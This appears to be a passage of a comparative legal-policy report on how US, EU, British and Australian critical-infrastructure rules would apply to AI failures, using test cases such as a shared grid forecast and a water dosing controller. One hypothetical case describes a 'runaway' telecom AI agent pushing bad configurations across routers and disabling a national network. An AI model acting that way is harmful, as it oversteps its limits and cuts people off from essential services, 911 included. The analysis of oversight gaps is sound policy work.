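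The following year, Congress required a database and, separately, a classified list of assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. After 2009 the department judged nominations for the list by comparing the consequences of a loss with set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and harm to national security. Of the 1,404 assets on the list in May 2021, 88 were in the top tier.

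The thresholds were more definite than the word "debilitating", but to nominate an asset, a state had to predict what would happen if it failed. Several states said they lacked the expertise to model complex systems well enough, and some declined to take part. CISA itself was among those who told Congress's auditors that the results were of little use.

Such a process would probably work badly for an AI model. The forecasting model might run in a data center in one state, belong to a company in another and cause blackouts in a third. None of the three states would have an obvious reason to nominate it, and the damage from a wrong forecast is harder to predict than the damage from a broken dam.

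The department and its partner agencies also keep a deliberately broad database, Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data. It has hundreds of layers, including truck driving schools and cruise ship terminals, because almost anything could matter in some emergency. An entry does not mark an asset as critical. In 2025 the department discontinued the public version.

### Systemically important entities

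National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden signed in April 2024, shifted attention from assets to organizations. It directed CISA to identify "systemically important entities," meaning organizations that control critical infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts." "Malfunction" is a much clearer fit than "incapacity" for a system that runs but gives wrong answers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* describes the list of these entities as non-public. The list was meant to guide federal priorities, including which organizations should face risk management requirements.

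An earlier list, under Executive Order 13636 of 2013, was narrower. That order barred officials from naming commercial information technology products, which would probably have ruled out a rented AI model. The 2024 definition contains no such exclusion, but it covers only organizations that control critical infrastructure. To qualify, the company behind the forecasting model would therefore have to control something that meets the 2001 definition.

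The memorandum contains the American wording that best fits an AI malfunction, but agencies have largely stopped carrying it out. In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14239 called for a review of it within 180 days and for a move from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one, without explaining in detail how the two differ. According to *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), CISA officials said that the executive branch had paused work under the memorandum. In June 2026 the review was still going on, and the text was no longer on the White House's public website. The blog Bureaucracy Times, in *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026), reports that a later GAO study found the same in August.

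### Essential services in the European Union

The EU's CER Directive defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or any part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. It defines an essential service as one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

Most of the directive's duties fall on critical entities, which are public or private organizations that a member state has identified individually. An entity must belong to one of the categories in the directive's annex, which covers 11 sectors, and must provide an essential service using infrastructure in that country. An incident must also be capable of causing a "significant disruptive effect" on that service or on others that depend on it. To judge this, governments consider:

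- how many people use the service, and how far other sectors depend on it
- how severe the effects could be and how long they could last
- the entity's share of the market
- the area affected, including across borders
- whether users have an alternative

Member states had until July 17, 2026 to make their first identifications.

This approach covers wrong answers better. An incident is any event that significantly disrupts the provision of an essential service, or could do so, so a plant that delivers unsafe water has disrupted the supply of drinking water. The word "necessary" is less helpful. If a plant cannot treat water without its AI controller, the controller is part of the critical infrastructure, but a forecast that staff could replace with an older method probably is not. If the operator later lays off the people who know the older method, the forecast may become necessary even though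 the software has not changed.

The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity relies much less on case-by-case decisions. It generally covers organizations in 18 listed sectors if they have at least 50 employees, or if their annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It also covers providers of public telecommunications networks and critical entities under the CER Directive, whatever their size. A member state can also include a small organization if disrupting its service could significantly affect public safety or health.

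Cramer says the EU has achieved, to some extent, the distinct definition that the United States lacks. Much of that clarity comes from the directives' annexes, but relying on a list can leave gaps. The annexes include cloud providers and data centers but have no separate category for suppliers of AI models. A company that sells forecasts to every grid in Europe could fall outside both directives unless its product also counts as something listed, such as a cloud service.

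### Australia's list of assets

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lists 22 classes of asset, from hospitals and ports to domain name systems. Several classes have numerical thresholds. An electricity network qualifies if it ultimately serves at least 100,000 customers, and a water utility's system qualifies if it has at least 100,000 water or sewerage connections. An operator can usually tell from its own records whether the Act covers it, which few American operators could do from the 2001 definition.

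The Act is also unusually explicit about software. It defines assets to include computer programs and data, and it recognizes harm to an asset's integrity and reliability as well as its availability. This language clearly covers a control program that runs but gives wrong answers. One class of assets covers commercial data storage and processing services that handle important data for the operators of other critical assets, and it could include some hosted AI.

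The government can also set different requirements for different classes. Gliddon (2026) reports in *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules* that enhanced requirements due to take effect in 2027 will apply to some classes, including electricity, water and broadcasting.

But a fixed list goes out of date, and its strict cutoffs can exclude important assets. A water utility with 99,000 connections is outside the main definition no matter how much its city depends on it. The minister can add assets, but someone has to recognize the need first. Australia's Department of Home Affairs quotes the Act's independent reviewer, who expects that "the framework will require continuous refinement" as new sectors and technologies become nationally significant.

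### The definitions applied to the test cases

The table treats each test case as if it had happened in the United States, in an EU country and in Australia. It covers only the general definitions, since sector-specific laws may have their own thresholds.

| Test case | United States (2001 definition) | European Union (CER and NIS2) | Australia (2018 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared grid forecast | Grids covered; model arguable | Grid operators covered; supplier probably not | Grids covered; model depends on who runs it |
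| Water dosing | Probably neither plant nor controller | Probably neither, unless the government adds the utility | Neither, unless the minister adds it |
| Telecom agent | Network covered, with the agent as part of it | Company covered, with the agent as part of its systems | Network covered, with the agent as part of it |
| Hosted model outage | Major grids and networks covered; model arguable | Larger operators covered; model only if it counts as a listed service | Larger assets covered; model possibly, as data processing |

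The telecom agent is the easiest case because the company runs the agent on its own network, and that network stops working. Whether the agent would count as critical infrastructure by itself makes little difference.

In Australia, whether the shared forecasting model counts as critical infrastructure depends largely on who runs it. Australian law has a class for assets that energy market operators own or operate and that are critical to a secure and reliable energy market. A forecasting program could fall into that class if the market operator ran it. If a supplier ran it, the program would have to qualify as data processing instead. American law has no such ownership test, but the model would have to count either as part of the grid's scheduling system or as "incapacitated" when it is badly wrong.

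The hosted model outage fits the American definition better because the harm comes from losing the model. The effect on any one operator might not be debilitating, but an official could add up the effects on dozens of power, water and telecom operators and conclude that the model is vital to the country. The EU and Australia would first have to find a category that covers the model.

The water dosing case falls outside all three. A utility that serves 4,000 people is vital to those people but hardly to the United States, and it is far below the Australian threshold. In Europe it would probably have too few employees for NIS2, and a government that looked at the number of users and the area affected would have little reason to identify it under the CER Directive.

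Excluding one small town's utility may be sensible, because national law cannot supervise every pump. It is less sensible if the vendor has sold the same controller to 500 such towns with two million residents in total, but size thresholds for each utility would still exclude them all. An American official could treat the shared software as a single virtual system, and an Australian minister could add it to the list, but someone would first have to notice that all 500 towns were using it.

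## What must American operators do?

Separate laws for each industry set the binding duties of American operators, and these duties vary widely. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow detailed security standards and can face heavy fines. Larger water utilities must assess their risks and write emergency plans, but they do not have to send either to the government. Telephone and internet companies have a few duties concerning emergency calls and disasters but otherwise mostly follow voluntary practices.

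### How a grid standard becomes binding

Reliability rules for the American grid were voluntary until 2005. That year, two years after the blackout of August 2003, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act (codified in Title 16 of the U.S. Code). Under section 215, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, certifies one independent organization to write reliability standards. FERC chose NERC, a nonprofit that relies heavily on the industry's engineers.

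NERC files each proposed standard with FERC, which may approve it if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. If FERC disapproves a standard, it must send it back to NERC. FERC cannot rewrite the text itself, but it can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject.

After FERC approves a standard, all "users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" must comply. EZ-pdh's *Introduction and Executive Summary*, a training text, notes that these include city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, which are exempt from most of FERC's economic regulation.

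NERC can penalize an operator for a violation after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, and the penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after filing. The operator has 30 days to ask FERC to review it. A penalty must reasonably relate to the seriousness of the violation and account for any effort to fix the problem promptly. FERC can also act on its own, even against an operator that is about to break a standard. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards.

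Section 215 is meant to prevent instability, uncontrolled separation (the grid breaking into pieces) and cascading failures. It defines a cybersecurity incident as a malicious act or suspicious event, which excludes accidental software errors. But its definition of reliable operation also covers the "unanticipated failure of system elements," so FERC and NERC could probably write a standard about AI malfunctions.

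The law does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii. It also does not authorize FERC or NERC to order the construction of new power plants or to enforce standards for adequacy, meaning whether a region has enough electricity to meet demand. States keep that responsibility.

### Grading systems by impact

The NERC CIP standards are the security rules within this system. They require each company to sort the computer systems that run its part of the grid into three levels, according to the harm that could follow from their loss or misuse. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, a version of the grading standard that NERC's board adopted in December 2024, includes these criteria:

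| Impact | Examples of what qualifies |
|---|---|
| High | Systems at the control centers of regional reliability coordinators, or of operators that balance at least 3,000 megawatts of generation |
| Medium | Shared systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts at one power plant within 15 minutes; systems associated with transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or more |
| Low | Systems at other power plants, substations and control centers within the scope of the standards |

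A company must review its list at least every 15 months, and a senior manager or delegate must approve it. Companies have the most duties for high and medium systems. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*, which introduced the three levels in 2013, describes controls on electronic access, system security, incident response, recovery and changes to equipment settings. Staff with access need training and background checks, and separate standards cover suppliers.

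Companies have much lighter duties for low-impact systems and don't have to list them individually. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up* points out that there are a great many of these systems. NERC (2026) acknowledges in a review of its own standards that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium and high levels.

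In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved stronger controls on remote access to low-impact systems because someone could attack many of them together. The same reasoning applies to accidents. If hundreds of small power plants run the same faulty AI controller, each plant is low-impact alone, but together they could matter as much as a large plant. The new controls authenticate people who log in remotely, so they would not address a fault in software that already has permission to run.

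### Why local distribution mostly falls outside

Section 215 excludes facilities used in local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that carry power from substations to homes. CIP-002-8 applies to distribution companies only for certain equipment that protects or restores the larger grid, such as automatic systems that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more of demand. State regulators oversee the rest, and their rules vary.

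*Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the exclusion as a flaw. It describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had access to the control network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for nearly a year.

Federal standards generally exclude local distribution because a failure on one town's lines rarely spreads to another state, and because states have traditionally supervised local service. This reasoning is weaker for software that many local utilities share. If an AI tool controlled home batteries for 50 distribution companies, the combined change in demand could affect the wider grid, even if each company's own equipment stayed outside the federal standards.

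### Is an AI tool a covered cyber asset?

What an operator must do about an AI tool in a control room depends mainly on how quickly its failure would do harm. The CIP standards apply to programmable devices, including their software and data, so in practice they cover or exclude the computer that runs the model. Under NERC's definition, reproduced in Certrec's *NERC Terminology Glossary*, a device is covered only if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm important grid equipment "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation." Operators cannot count spare grid equipment that would make up for the loss when they apply this test.

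A next-day demand forecast would probably fail this test, because a bad forecast made at noon may not cause a shortage until the following evening. ERCOT also sees a role for machine learning in giving operators recommendations during critical moments, and a tool of that kind is more likely to be covered. Coverage is less clear when a person must act on the recommendation before any harm can occur. It is arguably the person's decision, not the tool, that affects the grid, but an operator with two minutes to prevent an overload may have little choice except to follow the recommendation.

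An AI system that sends commands directly to generators or breakers would almost certainly qualify under the 15-minute test if a wrong command could damage or disconnect important equipment within minutes. The test covers the fastest-acting tools but leaves out planning tools whose errors take longer to appear, even though those errors may affect a whole region.

A system's rating can also depend on its location. CIP-002-8 gives a high rating to systems "used by and located at" a major control center. A model in a supplier's data center would seem not to receive that rating, even if it is essential to the control center.

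Even with full coverage, a forecasting model could meet every CIP requirement and still be wrong by thousands of megawatts. The rules on changes require a company to authorize new software and check that it has not weakened security controls, but they do not require the company to test whether a new forecasting model works in a record cold spell.

### Cloud services and AI since 2025

The older CIP standards assume that a company installs its hardware and software on its own premises, as FERC acknowledged in September 2025 when it proposed to update them. Modern systems often use virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several software-based computers that staff can move or copy. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards to accommodate virtualization. FERC was concerned that the phrase "per system capability" in the drafts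 would let companies decide for themselves when their equipment could not meet a requirement, so it directed NERC to keep some oversight of such exceptions.

Companies will have to identify and track virtual machines and the hardware they share, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026). The law firm adds that using cloud services may widen companies' duties concerning suppliers. The changes take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC asked for them in July 2024. AI can change a lot in nearly four years, so a standard written for today's tools might be obsolete before companies have to follow it.

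NERC has so far approached AI in control rooms mainly through studies. According to the American Public Power Association, a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations describes the grid's growing complexity and the rapid arrival of new products. White papers can shape good practice, but operators cannot be fined for ignoring them.

Some people in the industry have suggested rewriting the personnel rules so that AI agents could receive access the way trained and vetted employees do. A commentator in Energy Central argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid, because nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure that a problem, once fixed, will not return in a slightly different form. That is a good reason to keep large language models away from breakers, but a weaker objection to small, specialized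 models, which engineers can test much more thoroughly.

FERC has moved faster on AI's demand for electricity. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to develop mandatory standards for data centers and similar large computing facilities. These standards could address events like the 2024 Virginia incident. They would apply to data centers as customers of the grid and would not cover the accuracy of the models running inside them.

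### Water: assessments that nobody has to send in

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience and then write an emergency response plan. The assessment must cover malevolent acts, natural hazards, and the resilience of the utility's infrastructure, including "electronic, computer, or other automated systems." Utilities must review their assessments every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so.

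The utility sends the EPA a certification but keeps the assessment itself. CSIS criticizes this arrangement because the law sets no standard for the quality of an assessment. A utility could in principle certify an assessment that describes its AI controller in one line and omits what happens if the controller is wrong.

Most water utilities are too small for the law to cover. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) counts nearly 49,500 community water systems, of which 81 percent serve 3,300 people or fewer. The assessments are voluntary for these systems, which number about 40,000 and together serve 7 percent of customers, or roughly 23 million people.

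The larger systems have had trouble meeting even these modest duties. In 2024 the EPA reported that over 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law. The agency may have inspected the systems it was most worried about, so the figure may not represent the whole industry. The EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 large systems that year and found critical or high-risk cybersecurity weaknesses at 97 of them, which served about 26.6 million people.

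The EPA tried to go further in March 2023. States already inspect water systems every few years in sanitary surveys, which cover equipment such as pumps and treatment machinery. In a memorandum, the EPA interpreted its existing rules to mean that states also had to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology during these surveys. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had skipped the procedure required for new rules and exceeded its powers under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

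The court suspended the memorandum in July 2023 and the EPA withdrew it in October, so the court never finally decided whether the EPA's reading of the law was right. A similar attempt to add AI checks by reinterpreting old inspection rules would probably face the same objections, and a clear statute from Congress would be much safer.

### The July 2026 water attacks

In late July 2026, hackers disrupted water utilities across the United States by interfering with small industrial computers that monitor or control equipment. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27, according to a July 30 public warning from the FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). By early August the number had risen to at least a dozen states, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks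 on water systems* (2026). CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector during July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. That figure counts targets, and considerably fewer systems may have been disrupted.

Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) said the activity had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Officials found no evidence of contaminated drinking water, according to *Cyberattacks on US Water Systems Spread to Seven States, Iran Suspected* (2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA described none of the attacks as causing significant disruption. That seems inconsistent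 with CISA's report of boil-water notices, though the agency may have reserved "significant" for a prolonged loss of supply or actual harm to health.

Officials disagreed in public about who was responsible. Federal investigators suspected hackers backed by Iran. In April, EPA (2026) and other agencies had warned of attacks on water systems by groups affiliated with Iran. President Trump said, "I don't think there was an Iranian cyberattack." He blamed "incompetence" for the disruption in Minnesota (Combs, 2026, *Trump blames 'incompetence', not Iran, for Minnesota water system hack*). CISA's alert did not name an attacker.

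The federal response was mostly warnings, advice and offers of free technical help. CISA "urged" utilities to take equipment off the public internet, and the EPA offered voluntary assistance. The attacks were deliberate, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI controller would fail. But software controls pumps and valves through this kind of equipment, and losing control of it has similar effects whether the cause is a hacker or a fault. The FBI and EPA noted that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. They also found that several victims had similar setups installed by outside companies, so a weakness at one could be repeated at others.

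### Proposals for water

Congress was already considering more money for water cybersecurity when the attacks happened. A Senate committee had unanimously approved a water bill that would add cybersecurity to several funding programs, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). The money would help small utilities, but grants do not require anyone to meet a standard.

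The U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Schiff and Klobuchar introduced on August 7, would go much further. According to the *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, the EPA would set baseline cybersecurity standards that vary with a system's size and risk. The agency would inspect a representative sample of systems each year and could require them to correct problems. States with the capacity could take over enforcement. The bill would also authorize $300 million each for drinking water and wastewater systems.

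Under another proposal, modeled on the grid, an independent organization would write minimum cybersecurity requirements for water, and the EPA would oversee that organization as FERC oversees NERC. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) supports this approach, although it had joined the challenge to the EPA's 2023 memorandum. AWWA may have objected mainly to the EPA setting the rules through state inspectors, since utilities would have more influence over an independent body.

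The Congressional Research Service questions the comparison between the power grid and water systems. A failure on the high-voltage grid can spread across several states, while most water systems are not physically connected, so an attack usually stays within one community. Shared software weakens that distinction, because water systems with no pipes in common may still use the same AI controller.

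Both proposals focus on cybersecurity, so a utility could pass an inspection of its passwords and network connections without anyone checking whether an AI controller has a limit on the dose it can set.

### Communications: a few duties and much voluntary practice

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and internet companies, but it has set few requirements for how they keep their networks running. Companies must report large outages. Under rules from 2013, companies that deliver 911 calls to emergency centers must certify each year that they have taken reasonable measures on backup power, alternative circuits and network monitoring. In 2022 the FCC also required mobile carriers to arrange to let each other's customers roam on their networks during disasters, when technically feasible.

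Attempts to require more have often failed. After Hurricane Katrina, the FCC ordered carriers to keep eight hours of backup power at most cell sites. Wireless companies challenged the order in court, the White House budget office rejected part of it in 2008, and the requirement never took effect.

In January 2025, after Chinese hackers had broken into several large telecom companies, the FCC ruled that an existing wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. The commission withdrew the ruling later that year under a new chairman, Brendan Carr. Carr's side argued that the ruling misread the law and that cooperation with carriers worked better. CSIS cites the reversal as one reason cybersecurity in the sector remains voluntary.

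Most rules on how to change a network safely therefore come from the companies themselves, which usually have sensible procedures. On February 22, 2024, AT&T's mobile network failed across the country for about 12 hours after the company added misconfigured equipment. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls and over 25,000 attempts to reach 911. FCC investigators found that AT&T had not followed its own procedures for reviewing and testing the change.

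### The voluntary layer

Beyond these sector rules, CISA coordinates voluntary cooperation across all 16 sectors. Companies exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers, usually organized by industry, and CISA offers free security services. The Congressional Research Service found that some government programs attracted little interest, while others seem to have helped build active communities of experts.

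Companies are often reluctant to discuss their weaknesses where competitors, journalists or regulators can hear. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave them a legal framework for confidential meetings with officials, exempt from the federal rules that normally require advisory groups to work in public. The Department of Homeland Security abolished this framework in March 2025. The Trump administration also wanted state and local governments to take on more risk management.

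The planned replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR. In 2026 CSIS still listed it among the policy decisions that industry was waiting for. The industry centers continued to share information in the meantime. But a utility that discovered a strange error in a widely used AI model would have had less legal protection for discussing it frankly with officials and other utilities.

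States may handle some problems better than the federal government does, especially where they already regulate local utilities. But they are poorly placed to notice that the same AI product is failing in 20 states, because that requires seeing reports from all of them.

### Mandates or partnership?

Supporters of mandates, including CSIS, say that operators already have plenty of good advice but too many do not follow it. CSIS notes that even simple attacks still succeed, and it proposes enforceable minimum standards, with help for small operators that cannot afford their own security staff. It also sees some promise in insurers, which increasingly require basic precautions before they will cover a company, but warns that this could leave small companies behind. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that support grew for both stricter oversight and more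 money after the water attacks.

Supporters of partnership cite cost as well as operators' knowledge of their own systems. A uniform rule may force a small utility to spend money on paperwork when it needs that money for a new pump. The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 describes compliance as a "costly checklist." The Congressional Research Service says that the EPA and the states may lack the expertise to oversee cybersecurity standards, and that collecting every utility's vulnerability assessment in one place would create an attractive target for hackers.

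The water sector's record does not fully support either side. Voluntary advice left a lot of equipment exposed, but the high rate of violations among inspected systems suggests that a legal duty achieves little when nobody checks compliance. The grid standards come with audits and penalties, which probably explains why grid companies take them more seriously. But those companies tend to be larger and richer than water utilities, which could also explain the difference.

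For AI failures, the content of a mandate may matter more than whether one exists. Rules about passwords and remote access are useful, but they will not catch a bad forecast. Requiring operators to practice manual operation would help after an attack, a software fault or a storm. The FBI and EPA already recommend such practice to water utilities. Congress could make it compulsory without defining AI or predicting how a particular model might fail.

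### The duties applied to three test cases

In the shared grid forecast case, the three operators may not have broken any federal security rule. The forecasting model probably falls outside the CIP standards because its errors take more than 15 minutes to do harm. NERC's separate operating standards require a next-day plan covering expected demand and reserves, with further preparations for extreme cold, but they do not require an operator to use a second model or to check whether its neighbors rely on the same supplier.

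The blackouts might show that the operators followed the rules. Operators cut off customers in rotation to keep a shortage from turning into the cascading failure that section 215 is meant to avoid. Congress left adequacy, meaning whether a region has enough electricity, mostly to the states. FERC could still order NERC to write a standard on shared forecasts, but it would have to justify the standard by finding that shared forecasts make a cascade more likely.

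The water dosing case falls just inside the 2018 law, because the utility serves about 4,000 people. According to Business Law Today's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyberattacks*, utilities of this size had to complete their latest assessments by June 30, 2026, and their emergency plans six months later. The assessment has to cover automated systems and natural hazards, such as the storm that changed the river water, so a careful utility should have asked what its controller would do when the sensor became dirty.

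However, the law does not require the utility to install a separate limit on the dose or to have someone on site at night. State rules on chemical equipment might, depending on where the town is. Because each utility keeps its own assessment, the EPA could not use the assessments to notice that many towns had bought the same controller.

The operator in the telecom agent case has the fewest duties before the failure. No general FCC rule requires a person to approve an AI agent's changes, limits how many routers it can alter at once, or requires the company to keep a separate way for engineers to reach the routers. If the company also delivers 911 calls to emergency centers, its annual certification should cover backup circuits and monitoring. But duplicate circuits are little use when the same bad configuration has reached the equipment at both ends. Roaming on another carrier's network might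 restore some calls if officials activate the disaster arrangements and customers' phones disconnect from the failed network.

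## What must European, British and Australian operators do?

European and Australian law put general duties on operators in many industries, while American law mostly regulates one industry at a time. One EU directive requires operators of important services to plan for all kinds of hazards, and another requires them to secure their computer systems. Australian operators must do both in a single written program. Britain's general rules cover only the security of networks and computers, so it is less clear whether they apply to an AI system that fails by accident.

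### How the two EU directives divide the work

The European Union's CER Directive (*Directive (EU) 2022/2557*, 2022) aims to keep essential services running through accidents, natural disasters, pandemics and sabotage. The EU's NIS2 Directive (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) covers the security of network and information systems. These include any device that runs a program to process digital data automatically, so an AI controller at a waterworks qualifies.

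The CER Directive excludes "matters covered by" NIS2 to avoid regulating the same thing twice. An AI malfunction therefore falls under NIS2 if it is a cybersecurity matter, and should otherwise fall under CER. A company that its government has identified as critical is subject to both directives, so in principle one or the other always applies. However, two regulators may supervise the same plant, and each could assume that the other is responsible for a failed AI tool, although both directives require them to share information.

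Many medium-sized companies fall under NIS2 alone. If an AI failure at one of them doesn't meet the NIS2 definitions, the company has no duty under CER either.

### From a national risk assessment to a company's plan

The CER process starts with governments. Each member state had to assess the risks to its essential services by January 17, 2026, and must repeat the assessment at least every four years. The assessment must cover accidents as well as attacks, and consider how far each sector depends on others, including those abroad. Governments had to identify their critical entities by July 2026, and must notify each one within a month of identifying it.

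A company must assess its own risks within nine months of that notice, and its other duties begin after ten months. A company notified in mid-August 2026 therefore has until mid-May 2027 to complete the assessment, and its other duties begin in mid-June. In December 2026, many of the operators that CER is meant to protect have no duties under it yet, though countries that started early will be further along.

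The company must assess "all the relevant natural and man-made risks which could lead to an incident." It must then take appropriate and proportionate measures to prevent incidents, protect its sites, limit the damage, recover, and train and vet its staff. It must also describe these measures in a resilience plan and name a liaison officer to deal with the authorities.

These duties don't mention AI, but official advice on how to meet them does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (July 2026) recommend manual overrides for operational technology, with set conditions for when a person should step in. They also recommend keeping the ability to run equipment by hand "if the automated or AI-driven systems fail or are tampered with." They further suggest using equipment that fails safely and testing whether a company could still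 function in much colder or more erratic weather.

The guidelines are not binding, and they also recommend automation to prevent human error. An operator that followed all of this advice would automate a task and still pay staff who could do it by hand. That is probably right for a waterworks, but it removes much of the saving that made automation attractive.

### What NIS2 requires

NIS2 requires companies to manage the risks to their network and information systems, with measures that suit the size of the company and the danger. At a minimum, these measures must include:

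- policies on risk analysis and system security
- procedures for handling incidents
- business continuity, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- security in dealings with direct suppliers
- security when buying, developing and maintaining systems
- checks on whether the security measures work
- basic security habits and training
- policies on cryptography
- staff security, access control and a record of equipment
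- stronger login checks and secure emergency communications, where appropriate

Business continuity would help most after an AI failure, because an operator that has planned for the loss of a system can go back to older methods. But like the American security rules, the list does not specifically require anyone to check whether an automated system makes good decisions.

The directive treats larger companies in the more critical sectors as "essential" and most others as "important." Regulators can inspect and audit essential companies routinely, but generally act against important ones only when they have evidence of a problem.

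Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures and take training, and national law must allow them to be held liable for violations. If an essential company ignores an order to fix a problem, the regulator can ask the relevant court or authority to bar its chief executive from managing the company until it complies. This power does not apply to public administration bodies.

Each EU country must also set its maximum fine for an essential company at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an important company, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 percent. A utility group classed as essential, with €5 billion in turnover, could therefore be fined €100 million, though a regulator can impose far less.

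### Why telecom companies follow only one of the directives

CER's operator duties do not apply to banks, financial market infrastructure or digital infrastructure, which includes telecom networks, cloud services and data centers. EU lawmakers reasoned that NIS2 already places duties on digital companies that are at least as demanding, because it also covers the physical surroundings of computer systems. Governments must still identify critical companies in all these sectors and include them in national risk assessments, and they may add duties of their own.

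The exemption makes little difference to the telecom agent case. An AI agent that shuts down a national network has compromised the availability of a service, which is enough for NIS2 to apply. The requirement for secure emergency communications within the company also matters, because the engineers in that case lose their usual access to the routers. But the company has no CER resilience plan, and the Commission wrote its advice on manual operation for other sectors.

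### National laws that arrived late

An EU directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Each member state has to write it into national law, or "transpose" it. The deadline for transposing both directives was October 17, 2024, and few countries met it. In November 2024, the European Commission announced proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to fully transpose NIS2 (*The Commission calls on 23 Member States*, 2024).

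Most of them have since caught up, and by July 2026 only Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands were left. The Commission took those four to the EU's top court, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. CER was further behind. Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU* reports that in April the Commission had sued Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The Commission asked for financial penalties in both sets of cases.

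The Netherlands then approved laws implementing both directives, effective August 15, 2026. They add security requirements for about 8,000 organizations, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*. Ireland still had no NIS2 law later that month and could be fined for the delay, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). France's National Assembly had only begun to examine its bill by November (Marchive, *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l’Assemblée*, 2026).

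Two similar power companies on either side of a border can therefore have quite different duties. This is awkward when a failure, like that of the shared grid forecast, affects several neighboring grids at once.

### The electricity cybersecurity code

Electricity companies also have their own code, an EU regulation that has been in force since June 2024 and applies without national legislation. It covers companies whose computer systems matter to the flow of power between countries. Like the NERC CIP standards in America, it sorts companies by the harm an attack could cause, with basic controls for "high-impact" companies and advanced ones for "critical-impact" companies. Risk assessments for the EU, its regions, each country and each company follow a three-year cycle, and the requirements are being phased in over several years.

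The code sets more specific rules for the grid than NIS2 does, including rules on suppliers. But its EU-wide assessment covers only the consequences of cyber attacks, so it excludes a forecast that is wrong by thousands of megawatts because of unusual weather, even if that error causes the same blackout as an attack.

### Britain's 2018 regulations and the bill to change them

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 implemented an EU directive that NIS2 has since replaced, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a summary of the June 2026 Commons debate, describes them as the country's only cross-sector cyber regulations. They cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some online services. They generally apply to water companies that supply at least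 200,000 people.

These companies must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the systems their essential services rely on, and to limit the effect of incidents. Regulators can fine them up to £17 million. A separate law covers telecom networks. Its definition of a security compromise includes anything that harms a network's availability, performance or functionality, which would cover a runaway AI agent that disrupted the network.

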